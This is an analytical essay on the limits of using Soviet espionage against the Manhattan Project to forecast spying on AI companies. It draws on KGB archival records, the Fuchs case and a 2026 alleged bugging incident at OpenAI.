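# Limits of the Manhattan Project analogy for estimating espionage pressure on AI labs

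## What does the Manhattan Project comparison claim about spying on AI companies?

The Manhattan Project was the American-led programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It cost about $2 billion, five times the original estimate, and employed nearly one in every thousand Americans, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation. Most members of Congress knew nothing of it. The federation's *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* describes how army counterintelligence agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians, exterminators and gamblers to get close to suspected spies. Soviet agents and sympathisers still penetrated the project, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium design. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994)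 that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without help from spies.

Some writers on AI security now treat this episode as a precedent for the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They worry that foreign intelligence services will try harder to spy on these companies as the models gain strategic value. A spy would mainly want model weights and algorithmic insights, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats as the core sensitive information in AI. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a file of them can run to terabytes, but anyone with free access to the file can copy it and have the working model. Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how used to train a model, and one person can remember some of them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025)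 reports from interviews with researchers at leading AI companies that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

### Pressure, priority and yield

Espionage pressure is the total effort that outsiders put into stealing from a target, whether or not they succeed. For an AI company, it is the combined effort of many attackers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states. Attacker priority is how high one intelligence service ranks the target against its other tasks. Yield is the useful secrets that attackers obtain.

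Espionage pressure, priority and yield can change independently, though people often talk as if they rise and fall together. In 1944 Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist on the Manhattan Project, approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to spy. Hall was an insider (someone with authorised access who takes or passes on secrets) and a volunteer (an insider who offers to spy without being asked). Soviet intelligence gained a source on the bomb without assigning more officers to the search or moving the project up its list of targets, so yield rose while pressure and priority stayed the same. Conversely, an intelligence service can put a company at the top of its list, send its best hackers and get nothing.

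Most people know that Soviet atomic espionage worked, but a company estimating how many skilled people will be attacking it in two years needs to know how much effort the Soviets put in. That includes how many officers they assigned, what Moscow told them to look for, and when those instructions changed.

### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the comparison runs like this:

1. Soviet intelligence spied harder on the Manhattan Project as the bomb's value became clear.
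2. Advanced AI is gaining comparable strategic value.
3. So espionage pressure on AI companies will rise in a similar way.

The conclusion also depends on the usually unstated assumption that the bomb's value caused the Soviet spying effort to grow, and would have done so under other conditions too. Four differences between the 1940s and the present cast doubt on different parts of the argument.

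The wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union bears on premise 1. If it gave Soviet officers openings they would otherwise have lacked, some of the growth in spying came from opportunity and is weak evidence of how valuable the secrets were. The ideological volunteers also weaken premise 1. If people like Hall came forward because they sympathised with the Soviet Union, the amount of intelligence the Soviets obtained is poor evidence of how hard they tried to get it.

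One government ran the Manhattan Project and kept its product to itself, which bears on whether the comparison's conclusion holds for AI companies. Several competing firms now develop advanced AI and sell access to it, so rivals can learn from the product without breaking in. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download without having to steal them.

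The bomb's physical nature is relevant to premise 2. Someone who stole a bomb design still had to produce plutonium, while someone who steals a file of model weights has the finished product and needs only the computers to run it. If that makes stealing from an AI company more worthwhile than stealing from Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs, future espionage pressure could be greater than the Soviet precedent suggests.

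### Who uses the comparison, and for what

The most influential text is *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Its security chapter calls for much tighter security at American AI companies, including data centres cut off from outside networks, intense vetting of staff and shielded rooms for researchers. Aschenbrenner forecast that once rival states grasp the value of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), it will become the "#1 priority of every intelligence agency in the world". He expected China to then commit billions of dollars and thousands of people. In 2024 he thought that the Chinese leadership had probably not yet grasped the technology's value, and that this gave the companies some time.

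The atomic history in the *Situational Awareness* chapter is about keeping fission research from Nazi Germany, not about Soviet spies. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. In Heidelberg in 1941, Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong. With no published figure to check against, German physicists turned to heavy water, which *Situational Awareness* presents as the mistake that doomed their project. The story is a good illustration of what secrecy can protect, but nobody in it tries to steal anything, so it is not evidence of how hard a rival will try.

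Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, special forces operators and AI researchers. They use the Manhattan Project mainly as a template. A US commission on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, and they asked what it would take to secure one. They too expect attackers to give AI targets higher priority over time. They write that Chinese operations against ASPEED, a Taiwanese firm that makes about 70% of the world's supply of a small controller chip found in AI servers, will become a higher priority as more people recognise the stakes of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). They base such forecasts on their interviews and on recent Chinese hacking, and apparently not on the record of Soviet spying.

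Harris and Harris also disagree with Aschenbrenner about how much of the rise in espionage pressure has already happened. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and they doubt that the Chinese state could pursue superintelligence much harder than it already does. If so, a good part of the rise may be over, whereas Aschenbrenner, writing ten months earlier, expected most of it to come later. Attitudes in Beijing may have changed quickly in those ten months. But the signs that Harris and Harris point to, such as a very large investment plan and reported travel restrictions on staff at the Chinese company DeepSeek, concern China's interest in building AI. They are weak evidence of how its intelligence services rank their targets.

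AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) makes a third use of the comparison. It opens by describing Los Alamos, with its separated working groups, government housing and monitored mail, and asks what an equivalent for AI would need. The article relies on a report from the research organisation RAND, which grades security by the attacker it can hold off. The top grade is for security that can hold off intelligence services with upwards of 1,000 specialists who can run operations for years. The article concludes that rivals would consider nearly any effort to infiltrate a successful American project justified, because the project would give the United States so much leverage. It is reasonable to infer espionage pressure from the stakes in this way, but Los Alamos is an awkward model of security because Soviet intelligence had sources there.

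*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligence, explicitly mentions the Manhattan Project's leaks to the Soviet Union. Its claim is also about the yield of spying. It argues that sophisticated states may be able to steal model weights despite stringent security, so an American lead might not last, and it gives the leaks as an example.

The three-premise argument is partly a reconstruction. Writers who cite the Soviet spies mostly do so to show that secrets get out, while those who forecast rising espionage pressure mostly reason from how valuable they expect AI to become. Readers then combine the two, and the forecast gains credibility from a famous historical case that the forecasters did little to examine.

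The forecast may still be right, and people in the field already act on it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) compares the threats facing AI companies to those facing defence contractors, and Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (November 2026) describes how the companies recruit former intelligence staff.

### What critics of the analogy have examined

Criticism of the nuclear analogy is plentiful, and nearly all of it concerns other matters. Martin and Halina (2019), in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, were answering calls for a crash programme to build AI. They list five differences:

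- Physicists had done the hard science before the project began.
- Building the bomb was a clear and narrow engineering problem.
- Emigration and war had gathered the world's experts under one military goal.
- The state spent $2 billion, about $30 billion in 2019 money, on a single effort.
- Fear of a Nazi bomb drove everyone on.

They accept the comparison on two points: success means managing a technology as well as building it, and the scientists had little say over how governments used the bomb. They do not mention espionage. Their point about money is also out of date. Harris and Harris put expected infrastructure spending by the largest cloud companies at $300 billion for 2025 alone, most of it related to AI, though that total covers several firms.

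In *AI and the A-bomb*, which focuses on arms control, Klyman and Piliero (2024) judge the differences more significant than the similarities, mainly because private firms in many countries develop AI. By their count, companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has approvingly compared AI to the Manhattan Project. An article in The National Interest (2025) replied that the comparison rests on a misunderstanding, because the bomb came out of decades of scientific development, not three years of frantic work. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, contends that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

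One criticism of the analogy that was made for other purposes does apply to spying. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, American and British aircraft could use paper filters to collect radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, but no comparable signal is likely to mark the arrival of superintelligence. Premise 1 refers to the bomb's value becoming clear. If the value of AI becomes clear gradually, and to different governments at different times, the priority they give to spying on AI companies might rise slowly over years, or rise sharply for one government and stay the same for another.

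*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the broadest survey of this literature, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. The works cover four areas: the early governance of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Soviet spying comes up in one of the works, a 2022 study by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argued that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, so nobody should put off AI safety research in the hope of a long, secret lead. Hatz describes no work that tests whether espionage pressure rises with strategic value. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists information security in the Manhattan Project among the precedents that still need review.

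Espionage probably saved the Soviet Union two or three years in building an atomic bomb, which may have been enough to matter strategically. By analogy, spying on AI companies should matter most where their lead depends on ideas that a spy can pass on, and less where it depends on computing power. This comparison helps estimate the value of stolen information, but not how much effort will go into stealing it.

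### How to weigh a difference

Any two historical cases differ in many ways, so a long list of differences doesn't refute a comparison. Hatz makes the related point that a nuclear precedent can be useful because of a difference, if the difference shows why something will not work for AI. One therefore has to ask whether each difference changes the conclusion.

Some of Martin and Halina's five points affect the espionage forecast more than others. Fear of a Nazi bomb explains why the physicists hurried, but it gave the Soviet Union little extra reason to steal their results, so the absence of that fear today barely changes the forecast. The gathering of experts under one military goal matters more, because it meant spies could tell where to look and whom to approach. If those experts were spread over several rival firms, the pressure on each firm and the amount spies obtain could both change,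 possibly in opposite directions.

Similarities between the two cases also matter only if they bear on spying. Both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, but that has little bearing on spying. It matters much more that the rival can use what it steals. Holloway thought Soviet physicists made good use of the stolen material because they were so advanced themselves, and Harris and Harris credit Chinese AI companies with world-class engineering teams.

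The Manhattan Project is also a single case. Forecasters like to start from a reference class, a set of past cases that supplies a starting estimate, but one case cannot show which of its features caused the outcome. We can only tell whether value, alliance or ideology drove the Soviet effort by looking at who decided to spend more on spying, when, and what they knew at the time.

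## What made the Soviet effort grow, and did more effort bring in more secrets?

Soviet intelligence raised the priority of the atomic bomb in jumps, as its officers came to believe in it, but most of the best secrets came from people nobody had gone looking for. Much of the evidence is Soviet. In *Yellow Notebook No.1*, Alexander Vassiliev copied or summarised large parts of the Soviet file on atomic espionage, code-named "Enormous". The foreign intelligence service that kept the file changed its name several times, and historians often call it the KGB for convenience. Its rival was the GRU, Soviet military intelligence.

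### From a leaked report to a national priority

In July 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of six British physicists, concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and that Britain could have one within a few years. John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the KGB, passed on the report, and it reached Moscow in October. The KGB had gained a superb source, but its priorities did not change. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that nobody in Moscow acted on the report. The German army was closing in on the city, and a weapon three years away would not help in time. Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the secret police and foreign intelligence, also thought the material from his British spies was suspiciously good.

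Orders to collect came the next spring, after a Columbia University chemist named Clarence Hiskey told a friend about his work. In March 1942 he asked the friend, who worked for the KGB, to imagine a bomb that could destroy all of New York. When the friend scoffed, Hiskey angrily said that he was working on it. The New York station cabled the story to Moscow on 1 April, and four days later headquarters replied that it was accurate, if exaggerated, and sent seven questions. Six were about methods, progress and people, mostly American, and one was about how far the Germans had got. Vassiliev records no extra officers or money at this stage.

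That same April a young physicist, Georgy Flerov, wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet nuclear programme. Flerov had noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. The secrecy that kept the graphite figures from German physicists had therefore alerted a Soviet physicist to the project. A reviewer of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books thought it unclear whether the letter would have made a difference on its own. Its effect on spying is even less clear, since Flerov was asking for research and headquarters sent its seven questions because of Hiskey.

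On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee, the small group around Stalin that ran the war, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on nuclear fission and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible (order 2352ss, quoted in Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*). According to Holloway, Stalin had by then heard about German work on a bomb through a different channel from the British papers. The order made the bomb a matter of state policy but committed few people to it. In April 1943 the Academy founded a laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, and in 1944 the laboratory had 100 staff, including support staff.

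For the spies, more changed two months after the order, on 28 November 1942, when headquarters told the London station to take immediate measures to get more material on uranium. It explained that the leadership was interested and intended to reach "a decision of national importance". The station chief had to start on the task personally. Then, on 11 August 1943, a KGB plan made atomic work the "main priority" of the officers who handled scientific intelligence in Britain and the United States. This put the bomb first only among scientific targets, and the plan named one officer for each country.

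By far the biggest jump in Soviet effort followed the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later Stalin set up a Special Committee of nine people, two of them scientists, to get a Soviet bomb as quickly as possible. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) reports that he told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

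The spies' orders changed too. Pavel Fitin, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, wrote in August 1945 that the American use of the bomb put the subject "at the forefront of our intelligence work". A plan filed with papers from that October proposed new posts for scientific intelligence, with two people each in San Francisco, Canada and France, and five in Germany. It would also bring five physicists and chemists into headquarters and send 15 young scientists to study abroad and spy there. Even at its height, the KGB's planned expansion came to 11 new people in foreign posts, plus the students.

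### How stolen papers led to better questions

Kurchatov first saw the stolen papers, including a Russian translation of the MAUD report, in October or November 1942. In Holloway's paraphrase, he judged that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought, and that very good physicists had written the report. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, the secret reports overturned an assumption that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future. The November order to London, sent at about this time, was for details of the past year's experiments and the progress on building a plant, the information a physicist would want next.

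In 1943 Kurchatov told Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official responsible for the project, that espionage had let his scientists skip many laborious stages and had shown them new methods. Stolen papers had convinced him, his assessments gave officials a reason to order more spying, and the spies used his questions to decide what to look for. A cable of 10 April 1945, which American codebreakers later decrypted, shows this process. In it, Soviet intelligence headquarters called the latest material from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, "of great value". It noted that Fuchs had sent the first information it had received from New York on separating uranium electromagnetically, and asked whether certain data referred to fission by fast or slow neutrons.

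But the loop worked badly for much of the war. In March 1944 the New York officer responsible for Fuchs reported that the GRU, which had run him in Britain, had apparently neither guided him nor passed on any evaluation of his papers. The officer asked headquarters to assess each item and send more questions. A few weeks later Fuchs was still wondering what Moscow wanted. The expansion plan of autumn 1945 still included a request that Kurchatov's laboratory provide a "carefully thought-out" list of what to look for in each country. Up to 3,000 pages of KGB material in the laboratory had "barely been used". Soviet secrecy was probably one reason. Kurchatov could not tell most colleagues that the material existed, so he passed on its contents by suggesting promising lines of research at meetings.

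### Why the orders produced so little

On the day the 1943 plan made atomic work the main priority, Fitin complained to his superior that the results were unsatisfactory, especially in the United States. KGB and GRU officers were pursuing the same few scientists, he wrote, which wasted time and risked exposing them all. In August 1944 headquarters accused the New York station of "leaving the unraveling of this problem to chance". A stranger had brought a top-secret document to a Soviet office in New York, and the station had reported this in only a few lines of a list of enclosures, without identifying the person. According to a plan approved on 5 November 1944, the station had so far recruited only one agent for atomic work, and most Soviet information about the American project came from London.

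The historian John Earl Haynes, who wrote *Spies* with Harvey Klehr and Vassiliev, calls 1941 to 1943 barren years for the KGB's atomic work in America. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), he says the KGB never made successful contact with any of the scientists headquarters had first named. It approached Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, repeatedly until 1945, and he rebuffed every attempt. Its officers also spent years trying to recruit Hiskey, unaware that the GRU had already recruited him and told him to turn everyone else away.

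The only New York recruit mentioned in the November complaint was Russell McNutt, an engineer whose firm was designing a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Early in 1945 he turned down a transfer to the site. He had $20,000 invested in a summer hotel, the job paid $80 a week instead of $75, and there was no housing for his wife and child. Headquarters offered to make up the money, but he stayed in New York, where that spring he was doing routine calculations for water supply and ventilation. Another agent, "Bir", did take a job at Oak Ridge on KGB instructions in December 1944, but his handlers then could not contact him.

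The sources who had volunteered were far more productive. In late 1942 Bertel Broda, who worked on uranium in a Cambridge laboratory, wrote a report on his own initiative and sent it to the KGB through a friend. By August 1943 he was the KGB's main source on the bomb in both Britain and America, because his laboratory received American reports under an exchange agreement. Fuchs had contacted Soviet intelligence through the Communist Party while working in Britain. The British government then sent him to America, and the GRU handed him over to the KGB. He became the KGB's best source inside the Manhattan Project, though it had neither found him nor placed him there. The cable announcing Ted Hall's offer is dated 11 November 1944, six days after headquarters approved the plan containing the complaint about New York's single recruit.

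David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, is the main exception. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a network of engineers for the KGB, recruited him through Greenglass's wife. The KGB rated one batch of his papers "highly valuable". Even so, Haynes points out that his posting to Los Alamos was luck.

More effort did help once a source was in place. In August 1944 a colleague of Broda's left for Canada and gave him the key to a library of atomic reports. The London officers copied the key and arranged for Broda to mark a page in a telephone directory whenever he wanted a meeting, which he could do up to three times a week. They got every available American report in the latest batch. In New York, a shortage of people made it harder to keep in touch with Fuchs. His overworked courier, Harry Gold, missed some of their meetings, and after Fuchs moved to Los Alamos the KGB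 lost touch with him for months. More officers would probably have brought in more secrets, but mainly by making better use of people who had already come forward.

After Hiroshima, the KGB wanted atomic secrets more than ever but had less access to its best sources. In September 1945 headquarters learned that American and British counterintelligence were tightening the protection of atomic research. It told both stations to suspend several contacts for two or three months, but allowed a few meetings. In October the FBI detained a physicist who was a KGB agent. On 27 October headquarters ordered New York to break off contact temporarily with its most valuable sources, including all three at Los Alamos (Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass).

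### Why Soviet leaders doubted their own spies

In September 1944, after Soviet spies had been sending atomic secrets for three years, Kurchatov told Beria that the state of Soviet uranium work "remains completely unsatisfactory" (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, 1944). He wrote that the concentration of scientific and engineering power abroad was on a scale never seen before. The project sped up once Beria took charge at the end of the year, but in May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were still asking for only about 400 more people for the laboratory.

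According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway thinks Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency about it, even when the Americans were about to test a bomb. A KGB officer blamed Beria, who had suspected from the beginning that the enemy was luring the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work with no future. Holloway adds that none of the three understood how much the bomb would matter in international relations.

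Soviet leaders also had not necessarily taken in every report on file. According to Gold's account in Vassiliev's notes, Fuchs told him in June 1945 that the Americans would test the bomb around 10 July and, if the test went well, would soon try it under war conditions in the South Pacific. Holloway, who thinks Hiroshima took Stalin by surprise, said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Soviet leaders knew of the plan. Gold's account may never have reached them. The KGB learned the details of the Hiroshima explosion from an American general's press conference.

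A critical review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, disputes this picture of Beria. It argues from Soviet archives that he started and directed the atomic spying from the beginning of the war, and that he alerted Stalin to the British and American plans in early 1942. The two accounts can be reconciled, because an official who suspects a trap has good reason both to hold back money for a bomb and to order more spying to check. When the first rumours came from New York in November 1941, headquarters asked London to have Cairncross verify them. Wellerstein (2015) notes, in a reply to a reader of *Why spy?*, that Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the stolen material either and redid the work themselves.

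The KGB was therefore treating the bomb as a leading target about two years before the Soviet state put serious resources into building one. Soviet spying was well under way while the leaders still had doubts, so a government's hesitation to invest is poor evidence that its spies are holding back. This weakens Aschenbrenner's view that slow recognition in Beijing had given AI companies some time.

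### How much of the growth came from the bomb's value?

The reasons Soviet officials recorded for wanting more spying mostly support premise 1, that the effort grew as the bomb's value became clear. The 1942 order to London cited the leadership's interest, and Fitin's memorandum of August 1945 cited the use of the bomb. A KGB report of February 1944 traced the whole effort back to agents' reports that Britain and the United States were devoting large scientific and material resources to uranium. So the KGB judged the bomb's value partly by what other countries were spending on it. The KGB needed spies to learn about that spending, whereas AI companies announce much of theirs.

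Officials sometimes put other uses of atomic energy ahead of the bomb. In his August 1943 complaint, Fitin wrote that atomic energy would matter mainly for the postwar economy, and he treated the bomb as one military application. He may have been exaggerating, because he wanted the GRU to hand over its atomic agents, and that was easier to justify if atomic energy was not just a military matter.

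Some of the growth would have happened without the bomb. Stalin's purges had wrecked the KGB's American operation, and by early 1941, Haynes says, it had one experienced officer left. His deputy was a border guard who had come to America to run security for the Soviet exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair. The KGB sent new senior officers after America entered the war, because the United States was becoming the Allies' main arms producer and Stalin wanted every kind of military intelligence at once. Atomic secrets were only part of what he wanted. In March 1945 the New York station said its minimum aim was to get as much good material on the bomb as it already had on aviation and radar.

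The total Soviet effort is unknown, because historians have seen almost nothing of the GRU's files. The KGB file supports the prediction that an intelligence service will probably give a target higher priority as its officers come to see it as valuable, and that an event like Hiroshima can speed this up within weeks. But the file doesn't show a rate of increase that a forecaster could apply to AI companies. The orders of 1942, 1943 and 1945 had different triggers, and the biggest change came after Hiroshima had made the secret's value clear to Moscow.

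## How much did the wartime alliance help the spies, and what plays that part today?

The Soviet Union and the United States fought on the same side from December 1941 until the end of the war. Their alliance could have helped Soviet spies in three ways. There is good evidence that it gave Soviet intelligence officers more contact with Americans, mixed evidence that it gave sources an excuse for passing secrets to a friendly country, and weak evidence that it made American counterintelligence less watchful. The alliance with Britain probably did the Manhattan Project more harm than the Soviet one.

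### What the Soviet alliance changed

Soviet officials were working in America well before the war. Amtorg, the Soviet state trading company, opened in New York in 1924, and an embassy and consulates followed after the United States recognised the Soviet government in 1933. Soviet intelligence officers used all of them as cover. The war gave Moscow a respectable reason to send many more people. A Soviet purchasing commission in Washington, which handled supplies under Lend-Lease, the American aid programme, had hundreds of staff who dealt with American factories and officials.

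Early in 1943 the commission even ordered uranium metal and uranium compounds, and General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, let the order through. According to Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, Groves feared that a refusal might alert Moscow to the project. He could have refused an enemy without revealing anything, but an ally would have wondered why. A congressional committee was still holding hearings on the uranium sales in 1950.

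Volunteers also needed someone to approach. Ted Hall found a Soviet representative in New York, and so did the stranger who left a top-secret document there in 1944. But an embassy and a trading company would have given them enough people to approach, and Fuchs made his first contact through the Communist Party in Britain. The wartime missions probably helped the KGB look after its sources more than they helped it find them. Even that help was limited, since the New York station had too few people to keep in touch with Fuchs.

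Two men who were asked for secret information later said the request was presented as help for an ally. Early in 1943 an official at the Soviet consulate in San Francisco asked George Eltenton, a British chemical engineer who worked nearby, to find out about research at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. Eltenton went to Haakon Chevalier, a friend of Robert Oppenheimer, and Chevalier raised it with Oppenheimer, who refused. When Oppenheimer described the approach to army counterintelligence that August, he said its purpose was to make up for the poor official exchange of information with the Russians, who were fighting for their lives. David Greenglass testified in 1951 that Julius Rosenberg had recruited him by arguing that Russia was an ally and deserved the information. Oppenheimer and Greenglass both had reason to make the request sound innocent, especially Greenglass, who had agreed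 to it.

The most committed sources did not need the alliance as an excuse. John Cairncross was spying for the Soviet Union while it still had a non-aggression pact with Germany. Fuchs went on passing secrets until 1949, long after the alliance had collapsed. Hall's explanation, as recorded in Vassiliev's notes, was about which country the world could trust with the bomb, and he was thinking of the coming peace conference. The excuse may have mattered more for people like Greenglass, who needed persuading.

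### Was American security looking the other way?

In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. Groves testified that within about two weeks of taking charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, he had no doubt that Russia was the enemy, and that he ran the project on that basis. He added that he had never shared the country's view of Russia as a gallant ally.

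Groves was speaking in the middle of the Cold War, four years after Fuchs confessed, and had good reason to remember himself as suspicious. But the wartime diary of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, gives him some support. Stimson wrote that on 31 December 1944 he told President Roosevelt that the Russians were spying on the project but had not yet gained any real knowledge of it. He was badly wrong about how much they had learned. By then Fuchs had been passing them atomic secrets for about three years, and Hall had recently offered his.

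The US National Counterintelligence Center's history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*, gives a less single-minded picture than Groves did. An important reason scientific leaders had handed the programme to the army was that they thought it could best keep the work secret from Germany and its allies. Project leaders assumed that Germany and Japan, "and even the Soviet Union", would eventually find out about the work and try to spy on it. The people whose backgrounds investigators checked a second time, more closely, were typically scientists who had recently arrived from abroad, especially from territory that Germany or its allies controlled.

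Still, the staff did pursue Soviet spies. In the spring of 1943, at Groves's request, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash began investigating suspected Soviet espionage at the Radiation Laboratory. Several of the suspects knew Oppenheimer, who had just arrived at Los Alamos as its director. On 29 June, Pash reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. He suggested replacing Oppenheimer, training a deputy who could take over, or calling Oppenheimer to Washington for a stern briefing, which was the option Pash preferred. He also wanted to give Oppenheimer two bodyguards. Oppenheimer would hear that they were protecting him from German or Japanese agents, but they would also keep watch on him.

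On 15 July Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared, although his security officers had reported that they "could not and would not clear him", as he put it in the *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Groves estimated that he had spent about 5% of his time in the army on security. He read the original interview reports on Oppenheimer himself because he thought security officers would miss the significance of much of what they contained. In 1954 he said he would no longer clear Oppenheimer. He understood the postwar law to leave no room for considering how useful a person was.

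Groves was right about Oppenheimer, who never became a Soviet source, but he applied the same rule to everyone. The project was short of scientists, so its leaders weighed each security risk against what the person could contribute. Groves later recalled that "speed of accomplishment was paramount". The army did remove some suspects. In 1944, after investigators had connected Clarence Hiskey, a reserve officer, with a Soviet agent, the army called him up and posted him far from his laboratory. But it missed Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass at Los Alamos.

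Complacency about an ally therefore poorly explains why the Manhattan Project's leaders failed to stop Soviet spies. Groves distrusted the Soviet Union and his staff looked for its spies, but it still got the plutonium bomb design. The main problem was that he needed thousands of people quickly. AI companies racing their competitors to hire scarce researchers face a similar problem, however suspicious they are of China.

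### How Fuchs got in on a British clearance

In August 1941, Roosevelt proposed that Britain and the United States work on the bomb together. Churchill was unenthusiastic, partly because the British thought the United States, which had not yet entered the war, could be a security liability. But according to the Nuclear Museum, Soviet spies, including Fuchs and the diplomat Donald Maclean, had already infiltrated the British project.

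Two years later the positions had reversed, and the Americans were far ahead. The US Army had cut the exchange of information with Britain to little beyond heavy water and gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation with an agreement signed at Quebec in August 1943, and Britain began assembling a team to send to America. Nineteen British scientists eventually worked at Los Alamos, according to a history by the Los Alamos National Laboratory. Some of them, including Fuchs, were refugees from Germany.

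Fuchs reached Los Alamos through a series of ordinary decisions about where a good physicist would be useful. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes him as first a member of a small British team in New York that was helping with the American gaseous diffusion programme. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist he had worked with in Birmingham, was on the same team. Oppenheimer asked for Peierls at Los Alamos, and Fuchs followed him there in August 1944.

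Fuchs never went through a full American background check. Groves's office asked for assurance that Britain had cleared the members of its team, and the British gave it. MI5, the British security service, had a 1934 report in which the German consul in Bristol described Fuchs as a communist. MI5 gave the report little weight, partly because it came from an official of Nazi Germany. Fuchs had become a British subject in 1942, so his nationality raised no difficulty either.

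Groves could be strict with the British when something obvious caught his attention. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on their team, had refused to take British or American nationality. Groves accepted him only after James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, intervened and Groves interviewed Rotblat himself. Rotblat was not a spy, but Fuchs, who was, got in without such an interview because he had the right papers and a clearance from Britain, a trusted partner.

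In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves called accepting Fuchs a mistake, but said he could not see how he could have avoided it without insulting Britain by insisting on control of its security. I think this part of the story carries over best to AI.

An AI company that runs its models in another firm's data centre, or lets a contractor's staff into its systems, relies on background checks that someone else carried out. Asking to redo them can be as awkward as it was for Groves.

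### Who has an ally's access today?

The United States and China are open rivals, so an engineer who passes secrets to Beijing cannot claim to be helping a wartime ally. American officials hardly need persuading that China spies, and they can act on their suspicions more freely than Roosevelt's government could. In July 2020, for example, the United States ordered China to close its consulate in Houston, which it said was a base for stealing research.

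The United States and China have much closer economic and scientific ties than the United States and the Soviet Union had, even as allies. They trade on a huge scale, and their scientists publish together. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, about the same share as had taken it in the United States. There is no reason to suspect most of them. But for an intelligence service seeking access to AI research, they are a large group of people with relatives, friends and former colleagues in China, some of whom the Chinese state could pressure.

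Friendly states have other kinds of access. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI, which is a partner in a very large data centre project there. Investors learn about a company's plans, and a host country has some control over who can enter a building on its territory. These governments also want their own AI industries, which gives them a motive to exploit this access.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

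In October 2026 American prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with secretly recording conversations at its San Francisco offices. No jury has heard the case, and the details here are prosecutors' allegations, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Alfozan had worked at the company since July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents, and OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days.

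Security cameras had filmed Alfozan on several dates near the room where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Prosecutors also say he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder, add live listening and encrypt the memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

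FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, an "electronic, mechanical, or other device to intercept oral communications". The charge carries up to five years in prison, according to *Mand mistænkt for at ville aflytte OpenAI skal forblive anholdt* (2026) in the Danish newspaper B.T. They have not charged him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

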